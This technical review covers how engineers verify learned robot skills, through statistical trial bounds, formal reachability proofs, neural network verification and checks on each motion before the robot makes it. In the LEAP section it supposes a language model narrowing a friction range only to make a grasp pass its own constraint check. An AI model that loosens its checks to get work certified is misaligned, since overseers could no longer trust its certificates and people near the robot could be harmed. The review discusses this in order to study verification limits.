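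While an agent runs, Soteria checks each tool's result and aborts if the result breaks the tool's postcondition. He et al. explain that a broken postcondition means the contract was wrong and the "results of plan verification cannot be trusted". Aborting is reasonable for software, where a broken postcondition usually indicates a bug. But the contract of a learned robot skill allows for some failures, so a robot that aborted after every failure would often leave its task unfinished.

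The environment can also violate the assumptions. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) deals with controllers that guarantee the robot will satisfy its task if the environment behaves as assumed. In its example, a robot carries a full cup between tables, and the controller assumes that a cup can become empty only while it is on a table. When the cup becomes empty in the robot's grip, the guarantee no longer applies, and the robot's route would take the empty cup into a forbidden area. A language model proposes a new skill that takes the robot back, and a formal tool checks whether the task is possible with that skill. The check uses the skill's symbolic description, so it holds only "assuming the abstraction matches the physical world", as Meng and colleagues write of such methods in general.

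A plan proof is valuable if the skills satisfy their contracts. Suppose a verifier has shown that each of five skills leaves the world in a state that meets the next one's precondition. If each skill succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time from every such state, the whole plan succeeds at least 77 per cent of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, π0.5 usually failed at the second of two skills, mainly because of where the first had left the arm. A plan checker would have approved all of those sequences unless the written preconditions mentioned the arm's position.

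## Testing and proving what a low-level skill does

The figure of 77 per cent for a verified five-step plan depends on each skill succeeding at least 95 per cent of the time from every state the plan can produce. Engineers can test this by running the skill many times, or try to prove it by analysing the network that controls the skill. Trials work with a policy of any size but give only a statistical result. A proof can cover every state in a defined set, but so far only for networks much smaller than a VLA.

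### From trials to a bound

A short test supports a weaker claim than its success rate suggests, and the exact binomial bound gives the size of the difference. Suppose a skill succeeds in k of n independent trials, and the engineer accepts a risk d of reaching a wrong conclusion. The lower bound on the skill's reliability is the value of p that solves:

> Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = d

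Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The left-hand side is the chance that a skill with reliability p would do at least this well. If the true reliability were lower than the solution, a result this good would have a probability below d. For 95 per cent confidence, d is 0.05.

Rui and colleagues recorded 28 successes in 29 runs for picking things up, which supports a reliability of only about 85 per cent. Even six successes in six runs would support only about 61 per cent.

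If no trial fails, the equation reduces to pⁿ = d. The number of trials needed to show that the failure rate is at most e is then:

> n = ln(d) / ln(1 − e), rounded up

| Reliability to show with 95% confidence | Trials, if none may fail | Trials, if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each additional nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials. At one trial a minute, the 2,995 trials needed for 99.9 per cent reliability take about 50 hours, and the 299,572 needed for 99.999 per cent would take 208 days without a break. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) call testing infeasible at that level and give this as a reason for seeking proofs.

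Published bounds for the same result can differ because researchers use different conventions. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a lower bound of 83.2 per cent, and the formula above gives 86.1 per cent. Their interval is two-sided, so it divides the 5 per cent risk between an upper and a lower limit. A one-sided bound suits a contract better, since a skill does not break the contract by succeeding more often than promised.

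### Ten skills in a row

A planner usually needs more than one skill. The chance that at least one skill fails is no greater than the sum of the individual chances of failure (the union bound). Ten skills that each fail at most 1 per cent of the time therefore complete a ten-step plan at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if the failures are not independent, but each skill's failure rate must stay at or below 1 per cent in the states that the earlier skills leave behind.

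The confidence level has to cover all ten skills as well. If each bound has a 5 per cent risk of being wrong, the risk that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50 per cent. To keep the joint risk at 5 per cent, the engineer can allow each skill 0.5 per cent:

> ln(0.005) / ln(0.99) = 527.2, so 528 failure-free trials per skill

Testing each skill in the library separately takes 5,280 trials in total. Testing the complete sequence takes far fewer, because 29 runs without a failure show at least 90 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. Those runs also include the real handoffs, but they cover only one plan, and ten skills can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. Testing skills separately is worth the extra trials if the planner will combine them in many ways and the handoff condition holds.

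### Which states the trials must come from

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the situations the robot will meet in use. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this explicit by defining a distribution over real environments, which could vary in their objects, tasks, lighting, background, table texture, and the positions of the objects and the robot. The resulting confidence interval is for average performance over that distribution.

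A natural-language precondition such as "the cup stands upright on the table, within the arm's reach" describes a set of states but not how often each occurs. Two laboratories could therefore test the same skill under the same contract, one with mugs in the middle of the table and the other with espresso cups near the edge, and get different results that are both correct.

The skill that drops three wet cups in ten fails 3.9 per cent of the time when one cup in ten is wet, and 15.5 per cent of the time in a kitchen where half the cups come wet from the dishwasher.

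An engineer can put an upper limit on this error by comparing how often states occur in testing and in use. If no state occurs more than c times as often in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. Wet cups are five times as common in the second kitchen, so the limit is 19.5 per cent, which is above the true figure. If a state that occurs in use never occurred in testing, as can happen after a handoff, c is infinite and there is no limit.

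Testing each kind of cup separately means the results no longer depend on the mix of cups, but the number of kinds grows quickly. With wet or dry cups, full or empty, in three sizes, there are 12 kinds. To show 95 per cent reliability for all of them with 95 per cent joint confidence, the engineer needs 107 failure-free trials of each kind, or 1,284 in total. The trials for each kind must still use a representative sample of positions and lighting.

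The formula also requires the trials to be independent. According to Gao and colleagues, robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. If someone puts the cup back in nearly the same place 59 times, the test provides much less evidence than 59 independent trials would.

### How to run the test

The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes what it calls the field's reference protocol for evaluating policies. Experimenters write down the success criteria before they start, and someone who didn't write the criteria scores the runs. They overlay camera images to give each policy the same starting positions. They alternate between policies within a session without knowing which one is running, and report counts instead of percentages.

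The review agrees with these rules but adds that following them does not ensure a large enough sample. It recommends about 100 real runs for each success rate reported, for a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs each task ten times and warns that the margin for a single task is then about 30 points when the success rate is near 50 per cent. It also recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about individual tasks. The benchmark's average over all tasks is much more precise, but a planner choosing a skill needs the figure for that skill.

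Better reporting is possible even with small samples. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses ten trials for each method and task, and gives the 95 per cent interval for every possible result. Ten successes in ten give an interval from 72 to 100 per cent, and five in ten give 24 to 76 per cent. These intervals show readers that most differences between two such scores could be due to chance.

Experimenters must also decide in advance when to stop. A skill that fails 6 per cent of the time does not meet a contract that allows 5 per cent, but it will produce 59 successes in a row after about 625 trials on average. An engineer who keeps testing until that happens will eventually approve it. Sequential tests let experimenters check results repeatedly and stop early without increasing the risk of error. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops such a test for comparing policies, and it can also use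 performance measures other than success or failure. Partial scores are useful for comparisons, but a contract still needs a definition of success.

### Testing a plan that a language model has assembled

Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023), in *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, applied the zero-failure rule to behaviours that a language model assembles from described skills. They call each skill a motion primitive and define it by four parts:

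| Part | What it specifies | Example: moving to a cell in a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | All the values the planner could choose | Every cell |
| Accepting function | The values that are valid in the current state | Cells the robot can reach |
| Controller | The movement for a given value | A path planner and a motor controller |
| Outcome function | The states in which the primitive should end | Positions inside the chosen cell |

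The accepting function is a precondition, and the outcome function is a postcondition. The language model receives a description of each primitive and joins the primitives into a directed graph, whose arrows determine what runs next and with which parameters.

After each primitive, software issues a certificate if the final state is one that the outcome function allows. A run passes if the whole behaviour finishes and every primitive receives its certificate. The engineer runs the behaviour from N randomly chosen starting states. If every run passes, then by the theorem the behaviour succeeds from at least a fraction 1 − ε of the permitted starting states, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is the zero-failure rule rearranged. The theorem assumes that the engineer samples uniformly from all permitted combinations of starting state and environment.

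The composed graph inherits a list of things to check, but not a success rate. No theorem in the paper combines the reliability of separate primitives, so a new graph needs its own N runs. Those runs include the real handoffs between skills, so the result doesn't rely on the assumption that each skill ends in a state that suits the next.

In simulation, ChatGPT assembled a behaviour that explored a grid of 100 cells with 30 obstacles until it found a goal, then travelled between the goal and the starting point five times. All 100 test runs succeeded, which gives 99.4 per cent confidence that the behaviour is at least 95 per cent reliable. Benton and colleagues then ran it in 2,000 more environments, again without a failure.

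In the physical test, an arm used a preprogrammed motion to scoop sand from one container into another. The language model helped a user choose the position from which the arm's camera looked for the containers. The user asked for shifts and rotations in ordinary language until the view seemed satisfactory. Before each trial, a person placed the containers at computer-generated random distances from a set point. All 59 trials succeeded, which supports 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence.

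That figure applies to containers placed in this way, and the published procedure doesn't describe deliberately varying the amount of sand. The outcome function requires only that the arm finish near its viewing position, so the certificate as defined would also accept a run that spilled the sand, although the researchers did record whether the robot could perform the scoop. A statistical guarantee covers the condition that software or a person checks in each trial, so a poor translation of "scoop the sand" into that condition would weaken the guarantee no matter how many trials succeeded.

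### Success probabilities as an interface

For separate tests to support many plans, each skill needs a number that a planner can combine with those of other skills. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends a method the group introduced in 2021. It describes each trained subsystem by its entry conditions, exit conditions, time limit and minimum probability of success. From every entry state, the subsystem must reach an exit state in time with at least that probability. This is nearly the definition of a satisfied skill contract, but it lacks a separate invariant.

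Subsystems must also be compatible, which means that for any two, either all or none of the first's exit states are entry states of the second. The planner can then determine which subsystems may run next without the exact state in which the previous one stopped. Agia's planner has a weaker requirement, that the sets of exit and entry states overlap.

The planner uses a small model with one state for each group of equivalent situations, plus a failure state. Choosing a subsystem leads to its exit with probability p and to failure with probability 1 − p. The main theorem is that if every subsystem meets its minimum success probability from every entry state, the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. For a chain of subsystems, the prediction is the product of their probabilities.

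The planner can also work backwards from the reliability the user wants. It calculates the lowest success probabilities that would suffice, trains the subsystems that need them, measures the results and revises the plan if a subsystem falls short. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a labyrinth with at least 95 per cent reliability. The shortest route went through rooms containing lava, and one subsystem on it needed 97 per cent but reached only 88, because every action had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The planner switched to a longer route without lava and required 99 per cent from each of its five subsystems. The product of those five probabilities is 95.1 per cent.

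The method could also reuse subsystems it had already trained and tested to predict success in a new labyrinth before the robot entered it. A planner with a skill library needs the same ability, because it has to assess a new plan before the robot runs it.

The theorem requires a minimum success probability from every entry state, but the experiments measured an average. After each round of training, Neary and colleagues ran a subsystem 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used the observed success rate, which they acknowledge is only a rough estimate of the lower bound. If a subsystem succeeds in 297 of 300 runs, the observed rate is 99 per cent, but the exact lower confidence bound is about 97.4 per cent, and five such bounds multiply to 88 per cent. The model's predictions closely matched the measured success of the whole system, so the estimates were good enough for planning,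 but they don't provide a guarantee at a stated level of confidence.

The labyrinth also makes entry conditions easier to define than a kitchen does. In one version they are a list of positions and directions, and in another they are circles half a metre in radius with a speed limit of half a metre per second. A simulator can start a subsystem from any state that meets them. For `pick_up_from(cup, table)`, somebody would have to define the entry conditions in terms of the arm's joints, the cup and everything nearby, then ensure that every earlier skill ends in a state that meets them. The researchers also assume that the system can detect when a subsystem has reached its exit, which for a robot with cameras is the grounding problem.

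### Following every possible run

Trials can miss a rare bad state, but a proof covers every state in its model. Reachability analysis, the usual method for a neural network that controls a machine, follows sets of states instead of single runs:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the precondition allows.
2. Calculate limits on what the network could output anywhere in that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state.
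4. Repeat until the time budget runs out. Check that no set touches a forbidden region and that one of them lies entirely inside the goal.

In the cup contract, the starting set corresponds to P, the forbidden region to states that break I, the goal to Q, and the number of steps to b. If the check succeeds, no run of the model breaks the contract.

The calculated sets must contain every possible state, and they usually include impossible ones too, to keep the calculation manageable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, explains that such overestimates let the method handle larger problems than exact solutions do. However, errors can build up over time.

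Suppose a gripper starts 10 to 12 centimetres from a cup, and the controller closes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. The gripper can never hit the cup. A simple verifier subtracts the largest movement from the smallest distance, and the smallest movement from the largest distance, even though large movements occur only at large distances.

| Step | True range of distances | Range the verifier calculates |
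|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 12 cm | 10 to 12 cm |
| 2 | 6.4 to 7.7 cm | 5.6 to 8.5 cm |
| 4 | 4.1 to 4.9 cm | 2.4 to 6.6 cm |
| 6 | 2.6 to 3.1 cm | −0.1 to 5.9 cm |

By step 6, the calculated range includes a collision that cannot happen, so the verifier can't certify the controller. If it splits the starting range in half and follows each half separately, the smallest distance at step 6 is 1.3 centimetres and the proof succeeds up to that step. Real verifiers do the same on a larger scale. They also track how quantities depend on each other over several steps, or work backwards from the forbidden region.

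*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested these techniques on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural controllers. The required property was true in eight problems, and the paper's program, CLIPPER, proved it in six, taking between half a second and about 14 minutes. It failed on a spacecraft docking problem and on a quadrotor described by 12 numbers, and none of the other tools in the comparison solved either of them. A robot arm with seven joints needs 14 numbers for its joint angles and speeds, plus more for the cup. The controllers in these problems also receive the exact state of the machine rather than a camera image.

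### Why images and large networks remain hard

Much larger networks can be verified when the check covers a single calculation rather than a loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest record of this. Each problem combines a network with conditions on its inputs and outputs. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

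| Network in the competition | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Largest image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |
| Image classifiers built as vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0, one of the larger VLAs tested on LIBERO, has 4.7 billion parameters, 34 times as many as the largest classifier. VLAs are also harder to verify because they rely on attention, the operation that determines which parts of a transformer's input affect each other, and verifiers can calculate only loose limits on it. The vision transformer problems use shallow, narrow networks for this reason. Another set of problems includes transformers and networks of up to 68 million parameters, but those networks take only five numbers as input.

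The properties proved about images are also much narrower than a skill contract. For the vision transformers, the property is that the label stays the same when every colour value shifts by at most 1/255 of its range. One set of problems for indoor robots allows the camera to move by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof shows that the classifier's label is stable under small changes to one picture, but a contract condition such as "a cup stands upright on the table" covers an enormous variety of pictures, and no formula separates them from all others.

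To get around this, researchers replace the camera with a small network that generates the images it would capture. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for a simulated car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. The network turns two numbers, the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed, into a 32 by 32 pixel image, with adjustable inputs for conditions such as lighting. The verifier can then work with those two numbers instead of all the pixels.

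The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, the verifier settled every cell in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. It proved 6,536 safe and found a run that broke the safety requirement in each of the other 3,464. A few trials from favourable starting points could easily have missed these failures. With colour images, the verifier settled just over 80 per cent of the cells in 550 hours, and the researchers estimate that all of them would take about 3,600 hours.

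The colour result depends on a controller that processes the image without attention. In a test limited to ten hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe for that design, 55 for an attention network of similar size and 10 for one with 1.73 million parameters. The largest network, which had the fewest cells proved safe, estimated distances more than twice as accurately as the other two.

Extending the method to the cup skill would require many more cells. The position and orientation of a single cup take six numbers, and dividing each into 100 parts gives a trillion cells before the arm or other objects are included. The drawing network would also have to represent every cup, table and kitchen covered by the contract. Even for the car, Akinwande and colleagues note that the proof holds for the drawing network, with no formal link between its images and those of the camera it replaces. A plan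 proof has the same limitation, but here the model has to describe everything the robot might see.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 programs, including 94 for the fourth-placed program but only one for the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proving only the part that moves the robot

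Corsi and colleagues avoid verifying the large network by having a small one choose the action. In their design, FEARL, a large model reduces the image and the instruction to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, takes this list and readings from simple safety sensors and outputs the action. The verifier analyses only the small network and checks that its action is safe for every list the large model could send. The result therefore holds even if the large model misreads the scene or the instruction.

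One version used SmolVLA to guide a simulated wheeled robot through a room. Its safety sensor measured the distance to obstacles in 11 directions, and the rules concerned collisions. The verifier certified 91.2 per cent of the small network's possible inputs in about 45 minutes. Because it works by sampling, there is 99.99 per cent confidence that no more than 0.5 per cent of the certified region is unsafe. For the remaining inputs, a separate program checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. This eliminated violations in the simulated tests, but the success rate fell from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent.

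A related version, with a different large model, had no collisions in 18 runs on a physical robot. With the checking program off, the collision rate was 27.8 per cent. By the zero-failure rule, the 18 runs on their own show only that the collision rate with checking is below about 15 per cent. The certificate adds evidence that those runs cannot provide, as long as the sensors measure distance correctly.

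FEARL can prove part of an invariant, such as not driving into a wall, but it does not prove that the robot reaches its destination. It also needs a simple sensor for every condition it protects. For example, Corsi and colleagues say their method cannot yet handle a rule against placing a glass cup near the edge of a table, because the robot has to recognise the glass and the edge from images.

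## Checking a motion before the robot makes it

FEARL's proofs rely on simple sensors, which most conditions in the cup contract do not have. A less ambitious approach is to wait until the robot has looked at the scene and proposed a motion, then check that motion alone. This makes the claim to establish much smaller:

> certifying a skill: every state that satisfies P, and every motion the policy might make from it
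>
> checking a motion: one proposed motion, and every state consistent with what the robot has just measured

The planner can use a certified skill's success rate to assess a plan before the robot starts, but a check on one motion gives it no information about later steps. If no proposed motion passes, the robot has to stop or ask for help, which protects the invariant but does not achieve the postcondition.

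According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a formal check before execution can accept, reject or rank a proposal. For example, Safety Chip, a system the survey describes, removes any proposed action that would break a rule written in temporal logic. Like the proofs about whole plans, Safety Chip works with symbolic actions, but a check on a motion also has to deal with shapes, distances and forces.

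### Typed calls and a rehearsal in the planning scene

Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, describe a robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and other materials on request. Its planner, Claude Sonnet 4, can name objects and set a few limited parameters, but it never specifies a pose or a path. A call to pour has this form:

> pour(target, tilt, duration), where target is an object in the current scene, tilt lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, and duration is positive

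The software checks fields and types, as other schemas do, but it also rejects a call if a number is out of range or the target isn't in the scene. If the camera has found only cup_A and cup_B, a call to pour into cup_C fails. A call to pour into cup_A still passes when the user meant cup_B. To reduce that risk, the system asks the user which cup to fill when the request is ambiguous. Until the user answers, the language model can use the camera but cannot call any tool that moves the arm.

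Each accepted call starts a fixed template in MoveIt, a motion-planning program. For `pick`, the template generates possible grasps, discards those the arm cannot reach, and plans the approach, the closing of the gripper and the lift. The software then replays the whole motion in a 3D model of the scene built from the camera images. It sends the motion to the arm only if the path is continuous, within reach and free of collisions. This catches errors that the schema check cannot, such as a valid request for a cup behind a bottle. Neither check covers where the water goes, because the 3D model contains no liquid.

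Hong and colleagues compared the system with a scripted sequence of the same motions and with a language model that chose the order of the steps. They ran ten trials of each method per task on the real robot.

| Task | Full system | Scripted sequence | Language model without fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour from one container | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Pour from several containers | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
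| Pour several materials | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cluttered scene with all of these | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 20 of 40 (50.0%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

The version in the last column kept both the schema and the collision check, and lacked only the fixed order of picking, moving, pouring and placing. Removing other features lowered success more, to 40.0 per cent without a return to a safe pose between risky stages and to 25.0 per cent without retries. No version ran without the checks, so the experiment can't show their value or how many accidents they prevented.

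Hong and colleagues also tested the system on moving fruit into a bowl, where it succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the failed trial, the camera gave the wrong position for a fruit near the edge of its view, and the arm hit something while approaching the fruit. The motion had passed the collision check because the path was clear in the model of the scene.

### What a check on the route adds

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, come closer to measuring the effect of a check. They gave coding agents tabletop tasks with an obstacle that the robot must not touch. The prompt stated the rule and the agents mentioned the obstacle in their reasoning, but they usually hit it anyway. Stored skills made this worse when the obstacle was next to the target. The agents had acquired those skills in scenes without obstacles and replayed them unchanged.

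SafeHarness makes the agent propose a route as a series of points before the arm moves. Software outside the language model rejects the route if the gripper would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The software also accounts for anything the gripper is holding, since a route that is clear for an empty gripper may not be clear for one carrying a wine bottle. The route check ends above the target, so another component chooses how to make the final approach when an obstacle stands beside the target.

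The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra on 32 simulated tasks with ten runs of each. The evaluator counted a collision if the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre.

| Version | Task completed | Obstacle untouched | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with stored skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With route planning and checking | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| With the final approach as well | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

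Some of the improvement in the second row must come from planning a route and replanning when the arm gets stuck. Still, the rule had much more effect when software enforced it than when it was only in the prompt. A stronger model was no substitute for enforcement, since GPT-5.5 with stored skills left the obstacle untouched in 43.8 per cent of runs, more often than the newer Astra. On a real arm, with 20 trials on each of two tasks, the full system raised GPT-5.5's rate from 45.0 to 82.5 per cent.

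The robot still moved the obstacle in 8.1 per cent of Astra's simulated runs. Xu and colleagues say an approved route has "only a limited guarantee", because the software tests for one kind of problem, using approximate measurements of the scene.

### LEAP: describing every valid motion

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks many more conditions than a collision test does. A task such as picking up a mug has many correct solutions, because the robot can hold the mug by the handle, the rim or the side and lift it along many paths. A VLA produces one of these motions without defining what makes it correct. In LEAP, a language model instead writes the conditions that every correct motion must meet in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Other software then finds a motion that meets them.

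1. **Observe.** Cameras and other sensors provide beliefs about the scene. Each belief is an interval, such as a mass between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms, together with the evidence for it. A quantity that nothing has measured stays unknown.
2. **Formulate.** The language model writes constraints of three kinds. Goal constraints express the instruction, physics constraints cover matters such as friction and balance, and robot constraints cover limits such as the range of each joint. The model takes the physical laws from a shared library, and Lean rejects a formula that mixes units, such as one that adds a mass to a length.
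3. **Search.** A program without a language model looks for a motion that satisfies all the constraints. Preferences, such as a short path, only affect its choice among valid motions.
4. **Check.** Another program calculates the worst value each constraint could take, given the intervals and the robot's limited precision. If no worst value is negative, the motion is certified. On request, Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, also verifies a theorem that the constraints hold.
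5. **Execute.** The robot receives exactly the joint commands that passed the check. What it observes afterwards updates the beliefs.

Each constraint is a function g that must not be negative. Fan and colleagues call the set of motions that pass in every possible scene the robust feasible set:

> { q : gᵢ(q′, θ) ≥ 0 for every constraint i, every scene θ that the beliefs allow, and every motion q′ that the robot might perform when told to perform q }

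The search is local, so it can miss a valid motion. The check can also reject a valid motion because it is conservative, and a negative worst value means only that the motion might fail. If the intervals are too wide for a certificate, LEAP can draw sample scenes from the beliefs and report how often the motion satisfies every constraint. The user decides whether the robot may act on that estimate.

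### One constraint with numbers

Two gripper pads pressing on a glass with force N can each resist sliding with a force of up to μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. To hold a glass of mass m against gravity, they need:

> 2μN ≥ mg, or as a constraint, 2μN − mg ≥ 0

In one of their examples, Fan and colleagues set μ to 0.5, limit the grip to 15 newtons and put the mass of an empty cup between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms. Filling the cup with water doubles its mass. The check uses the heaviest cup in each range, which weighs 3.9 newtons empty and 7.8 newtons full. In the table below, the 5-newton grip and the friction range in the last row are illustrative and not from the paper.

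| Grip force | Friction μ | Least holding force | Worst margin, empty cup | Worst margin, full cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 0.5 | 5.0 N | +1.1 N | −2.8 N |
| 15 N | 0.5 | 15.0 N | +11.1 N | +7.2 N |
| 15 N | 0.2 to 0.5 | 6.0 N | +2.1 N | −1.8 N |

A grip of 5 newtons passes for the empty cup and fails for the full one, although the robot's motion is the same. In the last row, the pads may be wet, so the check must assume the lowest friction and cannot certify the grasp for a full cup. The grasp might still work, because the heaviest cup stays in place if μ is at least 0.26. If every value of μ between 0.2 and 0.5 were equally likely, the grasp would hold about 79 per cent of the time.

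This condition alone would allow the robot to lift the full cup by its rim with a 15-newton grip. Fan and colleagues also constrain torque, because a cup held at one side tends to tilt. They calculate that the pads must overlap the rim by 26 millimetres for the full cup, compared with 13 for the empty one. A pinch on the handle would need 43 millimetres of contact, but the bar is only 23 millimetres wide. Of the three grasps, only the side grasp is valid for the full cup.

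On a real arm, LEAP lifted the full cup by the side. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly, it put the gripper into the water. Fan and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a fully verified run. A person chose the grasps for the empty cup. For the full cup, the check covered a 3-centimetre lift, but the operator set the lift to 6 centimetres.

### How LEAP performed

LEAP scored higher than every system it was compared with on three simulated benchmarks.

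| Benchmark | Runs | LEAP | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, two-armed tasks | 420 | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| RoboCasa365, kitchen tasks | 50 per task | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, altered LIBERO scenes | 200 | 95.0% | 87.0% |

The scores for the other systems on the first two benchmarks came from public leaderboards, not from new runs under the same conditions. On RoboDojo, LEAP carried out only motions that Lean's kernel had certified, but about a quarter of the runs still failed. The benchmark also counts a run as a failure if no motion passes, which may explain some of these failures.

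The LIBERO-PRO results suggest that success depends heavily on observing the result and planning again. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 48.0 per cent of runs when it controlled the arm directly. With the same model, LEAP succeeded in 61.5 per cent when it planned once and 95.0 per cent when it could observe the result and plan a second time. The second attempt corrected 67 of 77 failures. Checking before the motion and observing after it evidently work well together, but the experiment compares complete systems, so it does not isolate the check's contribution.

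In the real-robot test, the robot had to put a ball into a bowl and then put the bowl on a plate. LEAP succeeded in 13 of 15 runs. GPT-6 Astra, which chose one target position for the gripper at a time, succeeded in 5 of 15. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference this large, but with so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the success rates are wide, at about 60 to 98 per cent for LEAP and 12 to 62 per cent for Astra. All the runs also used the same table and three similar tasks.

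Fan and colleagues then recorded 30 motions that people had made by controlling the arm remotely, half of which had succeeded. Before replaying each motion, they used LEAP and Astra to predict whether it would work. LEAP was right about all 30, which supports an accuracy of at least 90 per cent for motions like these, while Astra was right about only two. Predicting success every time would have been right for 15, so Astra's score suggests a systematic fault in its predictions or in the test, and the comparison is weak evidence about how well a language model can judge motions. LEAP's score is more informative because it shows that a set of constraints can evaluate motions from another source.

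### What a LEAP certificate leaves open

A certificate covers the constraints in the Lean file, and a language model writes that file. If the model omits the glass beside the cup, LEAP can certify a motion that knocks the glass over. The library reduces the risk of getting a physical law wrong, but the model still chooses which laws apply and how wide each belief should be.

As in VASO, the model can revise the conditions it wrote. When no motion passes, it may gather more evidence or change its beliefs and constraints, but not the goals. Suppose it narrows the friction range in the last row of the table from 0.2–0.5 to 0.3–0.5. The worst margin for the full cup rises from −1.8 to +1.2 newtons, and the grasp passes. Narrowing the range is reasonable if the robot has evidence that the pads are dry, but not if the model did it only to make the grasp pass.

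Mathematicians who use Lean face a related problem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) calls a successful check an important signal but advises readers to run some tests first if an AI wrote the code. For a robot, a useful test is whether the constraints accept recorded successes and reject recorded failures, as in the experiment with 30 motions.

Correct constraints can still be applied to the wrong scene. Suppose the robot's model lists a cup as empty and weighing at most 0.40 kilograms, but the cup contains water and weighs 0.75 kilograms. A 5-newton grip passes the friction constraint and the proof is valid, but the cup slips because the real margin is −2.4 newtons. Fan and colleagues list further assumptions: the arm follows its commands, the constraints hold between the points that the software checks, and contact follows the chosen laws.

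Checks can also reject motions that succeed. Fan and colleagues used fixed rules, without a language model, to derive constraints from recorded robot demonstrations, then tested them on other recordings of the same tasks. Of the 58 rejected recordings they examined, 15 were corrupt, 40 contained values outside the fitted limits, and 3 had slightly wrong timing labels. Video was available for 28, and in all of them the robot had completed the task.

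### Scoring several candidate actions

A VLA is harder to check this way because it outputs a short burst of commands at a time rather than a complete motion. In one of the real-robot experiments below, each burst lasts about half a second, which is too short to test against a goal such as "the gripper holds the cup". Several groups therefore have the VLA generate multiple bursts and train or prompt another model, called a verifier, to choose the best one.

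In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exploit the fact that a VLA reacts differently to different wordings. Their verifier is called CoVer.

1. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model looks at the scene and produces eight versions of the user's instruction. This takes about 11 seconds.
2. The VLA proposes five bursts of commands for each version, 40 in total.
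3. CoVer scores how well each burst fits the camera image and the user's original instruction.
4. Software selects the version with the highest average score, then the highest-scoring burst for that version. The robot carries it out, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so CoVer had few examples of wrong actions to learn from. Kwok and colleagues created them by pairing each instruction with actions from other demonstrations and training CoVer to score the true pair higher. They tested the method in simulation with instructions they deliberately worded in difficult ways.

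| Policy | Familiar scenes | New objects and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with further training on reworded instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π0 with both | 65.5% | 62.0% |

The paper's headline gains of 22 and 13 percentage points come from comparing the last row with the second, so both policies had the further training. CoVer alone beat further training alone by 13 and 12 points, and took about a quarter as much computation to train. On two real-robot tasks, CoVer raised the success rate by an average of 45 points over the policy with further training.

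Generating candidates causes most of the delay at run time. On one graphics processor, the VLA π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to produce one burst, 445 to produce 16 and 865 to produce 32. Scoring them added 7 or 8 milliseconds.

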